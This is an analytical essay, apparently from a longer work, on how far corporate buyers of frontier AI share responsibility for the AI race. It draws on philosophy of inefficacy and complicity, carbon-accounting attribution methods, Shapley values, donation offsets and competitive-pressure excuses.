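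The dispute isn't settled. According to *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect have been unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. For a small AI customer, the evidence on buffers is mixed because developers are few and plan carefully, but their growth makes that planning unreliable. A figure between $100,000 and $5 million seems more reasonable than either extreme.

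### A buyer spending $500 million

Much of this uncertainty disappears for the largest customers. Without a buffer, a customer spending $500 million has a 50% chance of causing the developer to order a $1 billion block, so its expected effect is $500 million, equal to its spending, as with the smaller customer.

With a buffer, a large customer can be very likely to make a difference even when a small one almost certainly won't. Suppose the developer will order another block only if next year's sales pass a certain level, and it expects its other customers to fall $325 million short of that level. Its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100 million, so its forecasts miss by less than $100 million about two-thirds of the time. The $5 million customer then makes a difference only if the others fall short by no more than $5 million, which has a probability of about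 0.01%. The $500 million customer makes a difference if the others fall short by up to $500 million, which is very likely.

| Situation | $5 million customer | $500 million customer |
|---|---|---|
| No idea where the threshold is | 0.5% chance, $5 million expected effect | 50% chance, $500 million |
| Others expected to fall $325 million short | 0.01% chance, $100,000 | 96% chance, $960 million |
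| Others expected to fall $800 million short | practically zero | 0.13% chance, $1.3 million |

The middle row shows that a buffer can make a large customer's expected effect greater than its spending. The last row shows that a wide enough buffer can absorb even $500 million, so size alone does not guarantee an effect. A customer of this size can at least learn more about its position by asking the developer during contract talks whether new capacity depends on the deal.

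Customers this large exist. Anthropic's five biggest spent an average of about $1.6 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. Dividing the spending decision among departments doesn't reduce an organisation's total effect. Many of these customers probably do divide it, and each department could argue that its own $5 million makes no difference. But if a hundred such departments together have an expected effect of $960 million, the average is $9.6 million each.

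Money may also speed up research gradually, without any threshold. Anthropic spent an average of about 60 cents on the dollar on research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $3 million of a $5 million contract went to research, enough to cover about 80 minutes of the company's research spending. The same share of a $500 million contract covered more than five days. Nobody would notice if a model arrived 80 minutes sooner, but a thousand $5 million contracts would cover eight weeks of research spending. If research sped up in proportion to funding, developers would have eight weeks less to prepare for each model.

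Hedden discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many people each flip a switch that slightly raises the voltage in a torture machine. The victim can't feel the difference between one setting and the next but suffers terribly once everyone has flipped a switch. Hedden argues that at least one switch must have made the pain worse, since a series of equal pains could not end in a greater one. If he is right, an effect can be real even when it is too small to notice.

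### Would another customer take its place?

A customer's withdrawal might also have no effect because somebody else may buy what it gives up. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* separates this from the problem of tiny effects. Some acts make no difference because, if one person did not perform them, someone else would do something similar. This problem can apply even to a $500 million customer.

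Economists can estimate how much of the lost demand other buyers replace by using two elasticities. The price elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The price elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%, and it is normally negative because people buy less. When one buyer withdraws a unit of demand, total sales fall by

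e_s / (e_s + |e_d|)

units, where |e_d| is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign.

Suppose that the price elasticity of supply (e_s) is 0.5 and that of demand (e_d) is −1.5, and that a company accounting for 1% of the market stops buying. Sellers now have more than they can sell at the old price, so the price falls by 0.5%, which is enough to balance the market. At the lower price, other buyers take 0.75% more and sellers supply 0.25% less. Total sales therefore fall by a quarter of what the company used to buy. If it had been buying $5 million of AI, other customers would take up $3.75 million of that, measured at the old prices.

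If computing capacity is fixed, e_s is zero and so is the whole fraction. Developers can't switch off capacity they have already paid for whenever prices change slightly, and they can't add more until new data centres open. If a customer leaves, they will sell the same amount of computing, and only the users will change.

Anthropic came fairly close to this position in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid high prices for short-term computing contracts. It would hardly have done so with enough spare computers. But it could still buy more, so its supply was expensive to expand rather than fixed. OpenAI cut its prices steeply in the same quarter, which suggests it had spare capacity, so the shortage may not have affected every developer equally.

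The formula measures how much AI developers sell, but the race depends on how much money they receive, which can change even when the amount they sell does not. With fixed capacity and the same elasticity of demand, a developer that loses 1% of its demand must cut its price by about 0.67% to attract replacements. It then sells as much computing as before but earns 0.67% less, so the departure of a $5 million customer costs it about $3.3 million. The developer loses nothing only if other customers are already waiting to pay the full price. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula describes a competitive market and frontier developers set their own prices.

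A company may also use the freed computing capacity for training instead of for other customers, so lost sales can speed up research at first. If a $5 million customer left Anthropic and nobody replaced it, the company's researchers might gain about $750,000 worth of computing, or 15 cents for each dollar of lost revenue. But Anthropic would lose about $3 million that it would have spent on future models.

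Supply becomes more flexible over time. McMullen and Halteman accept that when some people stop buying chicken, lower prices lead others to buy more, but they expect this effect to fade within six months to a year as the least profitable farmers leave the business. The AI industry would need years to adjust, because data centres take longer to plan than chicken production. If e_s rose from 0.5 to 4 over that time, total sales would fall by 73% of the amount a customer withdrew, rather than 25%. Replacement by other buyers is therefore a good reason to expect little immediate effect from cancelling a contract, but a weaker reason to think that a customer's spending over the next five years makes no difference.

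### Responsibility without making a difference

Some philosophers think that a customer could be responsible even if all these replies failed. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, considers a voter who believes that her vote for Hillary Clinton helps Clinton to win. If told that one vote almost certainly won't decide the election, the voter may talk about her duty as a citizen instead. Nefsky thinks the voter's original belief was right, because an act can make progress towards an outcome without making a difference to it. *What is the point of helping?* summarises the view as saying that such an act makes a causal contribution that is not superfluous.

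A natural reading is that a contribution isn't superfluous as long as the outcome could still fail for lack of contributions. By that test, Anthropic's customers in 2026 were helping to pay for its next models, because the company could not have kept to its plans without large and growing sales. Google's customers were helping much less. The idea still holds for corporate buyers, and it applies to refusals too. A company that stops buying may help to slow the race, even if its decision alone changes nothing, if enough other customers might do the same.

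*What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it must be a different one from Nefsky's. A more practical difficulty is that people can contribute to many causes and have to decide which matter most. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams argue that only the expected benefits of a contribution can explain why one cause gives stronger reasons than another. If they are right, a company with a limited budget for doing good would have to return to the calculations above, at least to decide how much effort to spend on its AI contracts.

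#### Complicity

A customer might also be responsible through complicity. Budolfson argues that the inefficacy objection applies here too: if one purchase does not change a factory farm's revenue, the shopper has not benefited the wrongdoer and so has not supported the wrong. This argument is much weaker for companies that buy directly from an AI developer, because the developer meters and bills each customer's use, whereas a chicken farmer receives no money directly from a shopper. Unless another customer was waiting to take its place, the buyer has clearly added to the developer's revenue, even if the developer would have acted the same way without it.

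Katz argues that customers can be complicit even if their revenue makes no difference. He imagines a measure that needs three votes to pass and gets four, from A, B, C and D. A's vote was not necessary, since the other three would have been enough. But A, B and C would also have been enough, and within that group A's vote was necessary. Katz concludes that A helped to cause the result. Similarly, if a developer needs $30 billion to train its next models and receives $33 billion, every customer can correctly say that the developer could have managed without its money. But some of that money still paid for the models, and no customer has a better claim than the others to have paid only for the surplus.

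How much this matters depends on the size of the contribution. Katz draws on Lepora and Goodin's proposal to multiply how bad the main wrong is by how much the accomplice contributed to it. They think a contribution counts for less if many other people also contribute, or if many chance events and other people's decisions come between it and the wrong. A payment to OpenAI is far removed from a catastrophe, because the company still has to train a dangerous model and something still has to go wrong. But if the wrong is exposing people to danger, which developers may already be doing, far fewer steps separate the payment from the wrong.

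This multiplication also answers a common objection to complicity, raised by Budolfson, that it would make almost every purchase wrong because even breakfast cereal depends on unethical energy and transport. On Lepora and Goodin's approach, a cereal buyer is slightly complicit, and nearly any ordinary reason justifies the purchase. A company that pays a frontier developer $500 million contributes far more, so it needs a much better reason. Of all the arguments that do not require the customer to make a difference, complicity gains the most strength when the customer is a large organisation rather than a shopper.

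Other accounts of complicity depend on joining in a common project. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people act together if they have overlapping ideas of a shared goal and each means to contribute to it. In his view, each airman who bombed Dresden shared responsibility, even if the city would have burned just as badly without him. Katz doubts that shoppers qualify, because someone buying a dress wants a dress and isn't trying to help the shop make a profit. Most companies that use AI to answer customer emails are in the same position. But a company that commits to years of spending so that a developer can build a larger model, or lends its engineers to help train one, does share the developer's goal, and would probably count as a participant on Kutz's account.

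#### What a purchase expresses

Katz also thinks that knowingly contributing to a wrong can conflict with a person's values or show disregard for the victims. The first of these reasons can also apply to organisations. Katz discusses the philosopher Kwame Appiah's argument that an organisation may have reason to sell its shares in a wicked company, even if the sale will have no influence, because owning them may conflict with what the organisation stands for. A medical charity or an insurer that campaigns on public safety could have this reason to avoid a reckless developer. A company with no such commitments would have a weaker reason of this kind, which is odd because it seems to reward low standards.

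Disregard is harder to establish. Katz treats it as closer to an offence than to a clear moral wrong. Budolfson doubts that buying something always expresses support for how its maker behaves. In his coffee shop example, one customer leaves a $20 tip and loudly curses the managers who made the staff work. Nobody would think that customer approved of the managers. A company could buy from a frontier developer while publicly urging it to slow down, though people might reasonably ask why it kept paying.

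These reasons may make abstaining good without making it a duty. Schwarz (2025), in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, suggests that many replies to the inefficacy objection support veganism in this weaker sense. The weaker conclusion may be right for a small firm, which contributes very little and might lose a lot by giving up a useful tool.

#### Sending a signal

In *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith focuses on what a purchase communicates rather than the harm it does. She calls the duty to address a harm "task responsibility", and it falls on whoever is best placed to act, whether or not they are to blame. Refusing to buy can be part of that task if it shows other people that the buyer is willing to act, since many may be holding back because they expect to be alone.

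Organisations can send much clearer signals than shoppers can. A bank, for example, can write to its supplier and publish the letter, which other companies may notice. McMullen and Halteman cite evidence that people copy their peers' visible purchases, especially when they are unsure what to buy, and that demand for alternatives makes them cheaper and easier to find. If companies behave similarly, a signal makes a difference by influencing other buyers, regardless of how close the developer is to ordering more computers.

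The signalling argument also differs from the others because it does not always require a company to stop buying. A large customer might signal more effectively by announcing the safety practices it would need to see before renewing. A company that wants to signal by cancelling has to give its reason, because otherwise the developer will probably assume that it found a better price.

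## How should responsibility be divided among buyers?

The simplest rule is to divide what a buyer pays a developer by all the money the developer receives. For example, a firm that spends $10 million a year with Anthropic is among the company's 250 or so largest customers. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic took in $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $35.28 billion in the year to September. The firm therefore supplied about 0.028% of Anthropic's revenue.

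Investors supplied money too. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion Series H funding round, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Adding this round to the total cuts the firm's share to about 0.010%. But Anthropic also raised $30 billion in February, and there is no good reason to count only one of the rounds.

| What the $10 million is divided by | Total | Share |
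|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 0.028% |
| Revenue plus the May round | $100.3 billion | 0.010% |
| Revenue plus both 2026 rounds | $130.3 billion | 0.008% |
| Annualised revenue, end of October 2026 | $80 billion | 0.013% |

In November, Anthropic received another $91.6 billion from its public share offering, after the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, raised $26.0 billion more. This money arrived after the twelve months in question, so it belongs in next year's calculation and will reduce every customer's share then.

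A firm asking how much of Anthropic's work it paid for should divide its payments by what the company spent. Much of the investors' money was still unspent at the end of September, when Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than the two rounds had raised. Revenue is a good stand-in for spending because it covered 96% of operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, so 0.028% is the better answer to that question.

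The choice matters more at OpenAI, because revenue covered about half of its costs in the third quarter. At that quarter's rate, a $10 million customer supplies 0.025% of OpenAI's revenue but covers only 0.012% of its spending.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of any percentage. If the firm keeps spending $10 million while other customers spend more, its share falls by more than half, even though it pays the developer as much as before. A share means little unless it is multiplied by the size of the harm, which may be growing as fast as the share shrinks.

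### What carbon accounting does

Banks have faced a similar problem in dividing responsibility for the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies they lend to. Many use the method published by the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015. Under PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2022), a lender divides the amount it has outstanding by the company's total equity and debt, then multiplies the result, called the "attribution factor", by the company's annual emissions. A bank that has lent $10 million to a steelmaker with $1 billion of equity and debt reports 1% of the steelmaker's emissions.

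Because every lender and shareholder divides by the same total, their shares can't add up to more than the steelmaker emitted. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, emissions are allocated proportionally because this minimises double counting when several institutions finance the same activity. The index company MSCI adds that the fraction's numerator and denominator must refer to the same date, which is also why November's share sale doesn't belong in a calculation that ends in September.

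The method still allows some double counting. The steelmaker reports all of its own emissions as direct emissions, the bank reports 1% of the same tonnes as indirect emissions, and an investor that controls the steelmaker reports 100%. The denominator leaves out the steelmaker's customers because carbon accounting has a separate category for purchased goods and services. So the rules divide emissions among the members of one group, such as the financiers, but different groups can count the same tonne.

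That is a sensible model for frontier AI. Customers can divide their spending by the developer's revenue to compare themselves with other customers, and investors can divide their investment by the total invested to compare themselves with other investors. Nobody should add the two sets of shares together. The same method works for a company like Google, which sells computing to Anthropic, resells its models, owns part of it and competes with it. Google has a separate share of responsibility for each role in which it pays Anthropic, and none of these shares cancels another.

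#### Resellers

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Customers' money also reaches Anthropic through software makers.

Suppose a toolmaker has sales of $1 billion and pays Anthropic $600 million, which is 1.7% of Anthropic's revenue. A bank that pays the toolmaker $10 million provides 1% of the toolmaker's sales, so it accounts for 1% of the toolmaker's payment to Anthropic. That is $6 million, or 0.017% of Anthropic's revenue. The toolmaker's 1.7% and its customers' shares describe the same $600 million, so they should appear in separate columns to avoid double counting. The bank may not know what the toolmaker pays for models, but PCAF tells banks in that position to start with estimates and improve them later.

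The toolmaker should keep its full 1.7% if it picked the model, even when its customers are also counted. A marketplace that only handles the bill for a customer who asked for Claude has done less. Carbon accounting makes a similar distinction for banks that help a company issue bonds without lending it their own money. According to PwC, PCAF assigns these banks only 33% of the emissions they would otherwise report. The 33% is a convention, and nothing suggests it is the right figure for cloud providers, but some discount for arranging a sale seems fair.

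Money that customers have promised but not yet spent is also difficult to account for, because long-term contracts help a developer plan. EY's *PCAF updates its Financed emissions and Insurance-associated emissions standards* (2025) describes an optional method for loans that a bank has agreed to but not yet paid out. A customer could likewise report its commitments alongside its spending.

The comparison has limits. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever paid for it, and engineers can measure it, but nobody can measure how much catastrophic risk Anthropic produced in 2026. A customer can therefore calculate its percentage precisely without knowing how large the total risk is. PCAF also designed its standard for disclosure and setting targets, so a bank's share of a steelmaker's emissions is not a finding that the bank did wrong.

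### Other ways to divide it

Spending may be the wrong basis for dividing responsibility, even though it is easy to measure. Dividing responsibility by leverage would put most of it on the few customers a developer most needs to keep. Anthropic's five largest customers probably have much more influence than their quarter of its revenue suggests. Leverage is a sensible basis for deciding who should act next, but it works badly for assigning blame, because a buyer could reduce its share by signing a long contract that gives up its power to leave, even though that would help the developer more.

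Dividing responsibility by knowledge has the same defect. Suppose two firms each spend $10 million, but only one employs people to read developers' safety reports. If the better-informed firm bears more responsibility, it can reduce its share by dismissing those employees. Judging firms by what they *should* know avoids this, but when one buyer learns about a danger, the others still don't become less responsible. It is better to treat knowledge as a condition for blame, or a lack of it as a reason to reduce blame, than to use knowledge to set shares.

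A rule based on benefit would assign the most responsibility to the buyers who gain the most. This has some appeal for deciding who should pay for safety research, since those buyers can best afford it. But a hospital that uses AI to find tumours earlier may gain more from each dollar than an advertising agency does, and that gain is also its justification for buying. The rule would give the hospital a larger share of the responsibility because it had a better reason to buy.

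#### The Shapley value

Economists have a more systematic method, named after Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. For a group N of n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what S achieves by itself.

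Suppose a training run costs $100 million and goes ahead once buyers have paid that much. Buyer A pays the developer $60 million, and B and C pay $40 million each. The buyer whose payment brings the total to $100 million gets the credit.

| Order of arrival | Buyer who completes the funding |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

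A completes the funding in four of the six orders in which the three buyers could contribute, so it gets 67% of the responsibility, and B and C get 17% each. If responsibility were divided by spending, A would get 43%, and B and C would get 29% each. A gets more under the first method because the run can't happen without it, whereas either B or C can provide the rest of the funding.

If the run costs only $80 million, any two of the three buyers can pay for it, so each could truthfully say that the run would have gone ahead without its money. The Shapley value still assigns each buyer a third of the responsibility. Its main attraction is that it holds members of a group responsible even when none of them individually made a difference.

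The results depend heavily on facts that outsiders don't have. Changing the price of the training run moved A's share from two-thirds to one-third, even though A paid the same amount. If there is no threshold and each dollar buys the same small amount of additional research, a buyer's contribution doesn't depend on when it arrives, and its Shapley value equals its share of spending. The proportional rule is therefore a reasonable default for anyone who doesn't know the developer's thresholds.

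The calculation also depends on who counts as a contributor. No training run happens without the developer, so it could be added to the $80 million example. The developer's share would then be one-half, and each buyer's would fall to one-sixth. Adding investors and chipmakers would reduce the buyers' shares again.

### Do the shares have to add up to one?

Each of these rules treats responsibility as a fixed amount, so more for one party means less for another. That is right when customers are splitting a bill. If they agreed to pay $1 billion for safety research, their shares would have to add up to that amount.

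Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If three people push a stranger's car off a cliff when two would have been enough, each is to blame for destroying the whole car, not just a third of it. The law in many countries treats liability to the victim separately from how the wrongdoers divide the cost. A court can hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, although the victim collects only once and the wrongdoers may then seek contributions from one another.

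A good reason to prefer this view of blame is that it would be strange if a firm became less guilty because other firms started buying too. If another 3,500 firms each started to spend $10 million a year with Anthropic, the first firm's share would fall by half, even though it had behaved no better and Anthropic had more money to race with.

Holding every buyer fully responsible is just as hard to believe, though, because it would put a programmer with a $20 subscription on a level with a company spending $500 million. Lepora and Goodin's approach, which weighs the wrong by the size of the contribution, avoids both results if it measures the contribution in absolute terms. A firm that pays $10 million is then responsible for a $10 million contribution, whatever others pay. The percentages are still useful for splitting costs and comparing buyers, while leverage is a better guide to who should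 act.

### Paying to cancel the harm

A buyer might accept its share of responsibility and try to make up for it through moral offsetting, which means paying for something good to cancel a harm one has done, as some travellers do for their flights. In October 2025 Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about charitable giving, published a model of how much the buyer of an AI subscription would have to donate to AI safety organisations to offset the purchase. He built it in Squiggle, a programming language that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, and gave it four inputs.

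- Each dollar of revenue raises a developer's valuation. Dickens takes $7 as a middle estimate, from typical start-ups, though Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue.
- Developers raise and spend between 5% and 20% of their valuation.
- Frontier developers together spend $66 billion in 2026.
- Cancelling all the harm they do would take 10 to 100 times what the AI safety field spends each year, which Dickens puts at $30 million to $100 million. The total is therefore somewhere between $300 million and $10 billion.

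With a single number for each quantity, a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the developer's valuation. If the developer can raise 10% of that increase, it can spend another 70 cents. All developers together spend $66 billion, so the buyer's share is 70 cents divided by $66 billion. If cancelling the harm would cost $5 billion, the buyer's share of that cost is about 5 cents.

Using the full ranges, Dickens obtained a median of $0.06 for each dollar spent and a mean of $0.87. The mean is much higher because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers. The result can't fall below zero, but it becomes very large when several inputs are high at once. The median and mean would be the same if the right donation were 6 cents in nine cases out of ten and $8.16 in the tenth. Someone who goes by expected effect should use the mean, since the rare bad cases contain most of the harm. The firm that spends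 $10 million would donate $600,000 a year using the median, or $8.7 million using the mean.

#### The model with 2026 spending

Dickens based the $66 billion estimate on the roughly $63 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised in 2025. He assumed that this money would last 18 months and that the three companies accounted for half of the industry's spending. Those assumptions actually give $84 billion, and even that was far too low. Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI's were about $20.9 billion. At that rate, the two companies together spend $154 billion a year. If that is half of the industry's spending, the total is about $307 billion.

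The donation falls in proportion as total spending rises. With everything else unchanged, the new figures are as follows.

| Developers' yearly spending | Mean donation per dollar | Median donation per dollar | Mean for a $10 million customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (Dickens) | $0.87 | $0.06 | $8.7 million |
| $154 billion | $0.37 | $0.03 | $3.7 million |
| $307 billion | $0.19 | $0.01 | $1.9 million |

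This seemingly good result for buyers depends on the model's odd assumption that the cost of cancelling the harm stays fixed when developers spend more. Each dollar then becomes a smaller part of the same total. If developers do more harm when they spend four times as much, that cost should rise too. If it rose in proportion to spending, the mean would still be 87 cents.

Two other changes would raise the figure. Investors valued Anthropic at about 19 times its annualised revenue in November, and using 19 instead of 7 would raise the means in the lower two rows to about $1.01 and $0.51. Dickens also counts the capital that a dollar of revenue attracts but not the dollar itself, which the developer can spend too. That omission mattered less when investors paid for most of Anthropic's work. The original 87 cents may therefore be about right for 2026, though largely because several errors offset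 one another.

#### Objections to offsetting

Dickens says the cost of cancelling the harm is the hardest input to estimate, and admits that the model treats safety as something money can simply buy. AI safety research may lack ideas and skilled people more than money, in which case a dollar paid to a developer could speed up AI by more than a donated dollar makes it safer. The problem gets worse if large companies also donate. If each of Anthropic's 250 largest customers gave $8.7 million a year, the total would be about $2.2 billion, more than twenty times what Dickens thinks the whole field spends. The last of those dollars would be unlikely to do as much good as the first.

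An earlier proposal, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, avoided the calculation by matching payments one to one. Its writer committed to giving $480 to two organisations that work on AI risk, the same amount as two years of payments to OpenAI. The proposal acknowledges that there is no principled reason for a one-to-one ratio, except that it is an obvious number for people to settle on. Dickens also rounded his 87 cents up to a dollar for his own donations.

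People who try to do as much good as possible with their money often object that a company should spend its budget for doing good wherever it helps most, which need not be on AI safety just because the company bought some AI. The same proposal replies that a public commitment shows others the donor is serious, because it costs the donor money, and makes it easier for them to join. That is a fair reply for a well-known company, but it supports the donation as a signal and gives no reason to think the donation cancels the harm.

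One reader of the proposal questioned whether paying OpenAI does any harm, since steady product income might make the company less reckless than short-term venture capital does. The financial record since then gives this little support, because growing sales have helped developers raise more money from investors rather than replacing that money.

Others object that donating to safety research cannot buy a company permission to do wrong. A man who pays for a stranger's operation does not earn the right to break another stranger's leg. AI risk differs in one respect, because safety research protects largely the same people whom a developer endangers. A donation that reduced the risk by as much as the purchase raised it would leave each of them about as safe as before. However, the amounts are so uncertain that no company can know it has achieved this.

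Carbon accounting suggests a practical compromise. PwC explains that banks may not subtract the emissions they help avoid from the emissions they finance. PCAF requires banks to report the two separately because figures for avoided emissions can be used for greenwashing. An AI customer could similarly publish what it paid each developer and what it gave to safety work, without claiming that its safety funding offsets those payments.

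## Does the need to keep up with competitors excuse a buyer?

A bank may reply that it has no real choice, because if it gives up frontier AI, its rivals will serve customers faster, cut their prices and take its business. Developers encourage this view. Dresser (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, writes in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that the question of how to use the most capable AI will define how companies compete.

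The bank could be offering a justification or an excuse. If it has a justification, buying was right, all things considered, and nobody should blame it, just as nobody should blame an ambulance driver for speeding to a hospital. If it has only an excuse, buying was wrong, but the circumstances reduce the blame. For example, a witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her children does something wrong, since an innocent man may go to prison, but few people would blame her much. A justified buyer can renew its contract without doing wrong, whereas an excused buyer should be looking for a way to stop buying.

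### "Everyone's doing it"

The philosopher Ronald Green argues in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991) that competitors' behaviour can sometimes fully justify doing the same. One of his five conditions is that refusing would cause unavoidable harm to whoever refuses. Going out of business can count as such harm if every way of refusing would lead to it. Green also considers whether joining in would encourage other people to behave badly, and whether refusing would discourage them.

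Richard De George objected in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the number of people doing something, but Green's conditions concern the consequences of refusing, which change as a practice spreads. A bank that refuses to use AI loses much less when none of its rivals use it than when they all do.

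The conditions only partly favor AI buyers. A small firm's refusal to buy probably won't discourage anyone, which helps its case. But when a firm buys AI and cuts its prices, it puts pressure on its rivals to buy too. Buyers therefore jointly create much of the pressure that each cites as an excuse.

In English criminal law, the defence of duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury, so financial ruin isn't enough. It also fails if the defendant had a reasonable way to escape. A moral excuse can cover financial threats, but it still requires that the threat is serious, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the harm done is in proportion to the harm avoided. English courts also reject the defence when someone knowingly joined a violent gang that then threatened them. A company that dismissed its claims staff in 2025 and now can't operate without a frontier model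 has a similarly weak excuse, at least if it could have foreseen its dependence.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year without AI. If only one adopts it, that firm cuts its prices, wins customers and earns $13 million, while the other earns $5 million. If both adopt it, both cut their prices, neither wins customers from the other, and each earns $8 million.

| | B refuses | B adopts |
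|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $5m, B: $13m |
| **A adopts** | A: $13m, B: $5m | A: $8m, B: $8m |

A and B each earn $3 million more by adopting, whatever the other does. So both adopt, although both would have earned more if neither had.

The table explains why sensible managers buy AI that they wish nobody had, but it doesn't show that they are blameless. If B is still refusing, A faces no threat, because it can refuse too and keep its $10 million. If A adopts first, it is seeking an advantage, and it creates the threat to B. If B has already adopted, A does lose by refusing, but it still makes a profit of $5 million. If every figure in the table were $6 million lower, the incentives would be the same, but a firm that refused alone would lose $1 million a year and eventually close. Whether the need to keep up excuses a firm therefore depends on how badly off refusing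 would leave it, which can't be determined from the incentives alone.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two insurers, including the people who bear the risk from frontier AI. The insurers' customers may gain from lower premiums, so an outcome that both firms dislike isn't necessarily bad for society.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a similar trap for any number of firms. In its model, firms that replace workers with AI save on wages, but the displaced workers spend less, which reduces every firm's sales. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI. With the paper's illustrative values for workers' spending and re-employment, automating the task saves the firm $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35. If there are two equal firms, the one that automates bears only $17.50 of that loss. If each further task is harder to automate than the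 last, firms automate 1.5 times as much as would be best for them jointly when there are two of them, and twice as much when there are very many.

The harm in this model is lost consumer spending, which falls partly on the firms themselves. Catastrophic risk falls on nearly everyone, so a buyer bears a far smaller share of it and has even less commercial reason to hold back.

### What refusing costs

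Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the share was 50–60%. A global bank can therefore say that many of its rivals use AI, but most small firms probably can't.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the wording of the question and the firms in the sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found much higher use, 69%, in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But 89% of the executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. For a firm with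 $100 million in sales and a $50 million payroll, falling behind by that much would mean paying about $700,000 a year more in wages than a similar rival. If the firm's profit is 5% of sales, that is about a seventh of its profit, before counting what the rival pays for AI. Such a loss would hurt the firm but wouldn't normally close it.

If most companies needed AI to keep up with competitors, adopters should be taking sales from everyone else. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) matched 1,296 listed companies that repeatedly reported using AI on calls with investors with similar companies that did not. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Their total revenue grew only 0.7 points faster, too little to distinguish from zero,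 and their employment grew more slowly. Adopters seem to have benefited more from saving on staff than from winning customers. However, some of the comparison companies probably used AI without mentioning it to investors, which would hide part of any advantage.

Other evidence gives the excuse more support. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a study of European and American firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms. In a New Zealand government survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, almost 60% of those using AI reported higher worker productivity, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked 21,559 American firms' AI spending to their staff records. The heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10%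 after adopting AI, while light spenders showed no significant change in employment.

However, *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence that AI users are more productive mostly because productive firms are more likely to adopt AI. Firms that developed their own AI were the exception.

There is much less evidence about survival. Reuters' *If AI doesn't kill your company, it will make it stronger* (2025) reports on research using American data from 2017 to 2021, in which manufacturers that adopted AI early became less productive at first. Those that survived did better later. Adoption itself put these manufacturers at risk, although they were installing robots, not language models.

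Nearly all of these figures describe AI that is now out of date. Models have improved enormously during 2026, and Anthropic's existing customers would be unlikely to have increased their spending ninefold in a year if they all found the product useless. The need to keep up with competitors is probably most convincing as an excuse in software. Rice and Guerrini cite field experiments in which programmers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and a small software company could be in serious trouble if all its rivals worked that much faster.

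#### Would a cheaper model do?

A firm can refuse frontier models and still use AI. If a cheaper model would keep it competitive, it has a reasonable alternative and cannot plead necessity. There seems to be little systematic evidence on how often a cheaper model would be enough. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, the technology executive Matt Rogers says that some open models are as good and cheaper, but that is one buyer's opinion.

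Dresser writes that models can already do far more than most companies use them for, which unintentionally provides a better reason to suspect that many buyers pay for more than they need. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, mainly in the form of subscriptions. Axios also relays a consultant's story of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month by accident, rather than to keep up with competitors.

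A buyer can test whether it needs a more expensive model to keep up with competitors by running a sample of last month's work through a cheaper one and having staff compare the results without knowing which model produced them. If the cheaper model is good enough for the tasks that make up 70% of a $10 million bill, competition can excuse at most the other $3 million. This test doesn't show whether buying the cheaper model would also fund the race to build frontier AI.

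### Three buyers

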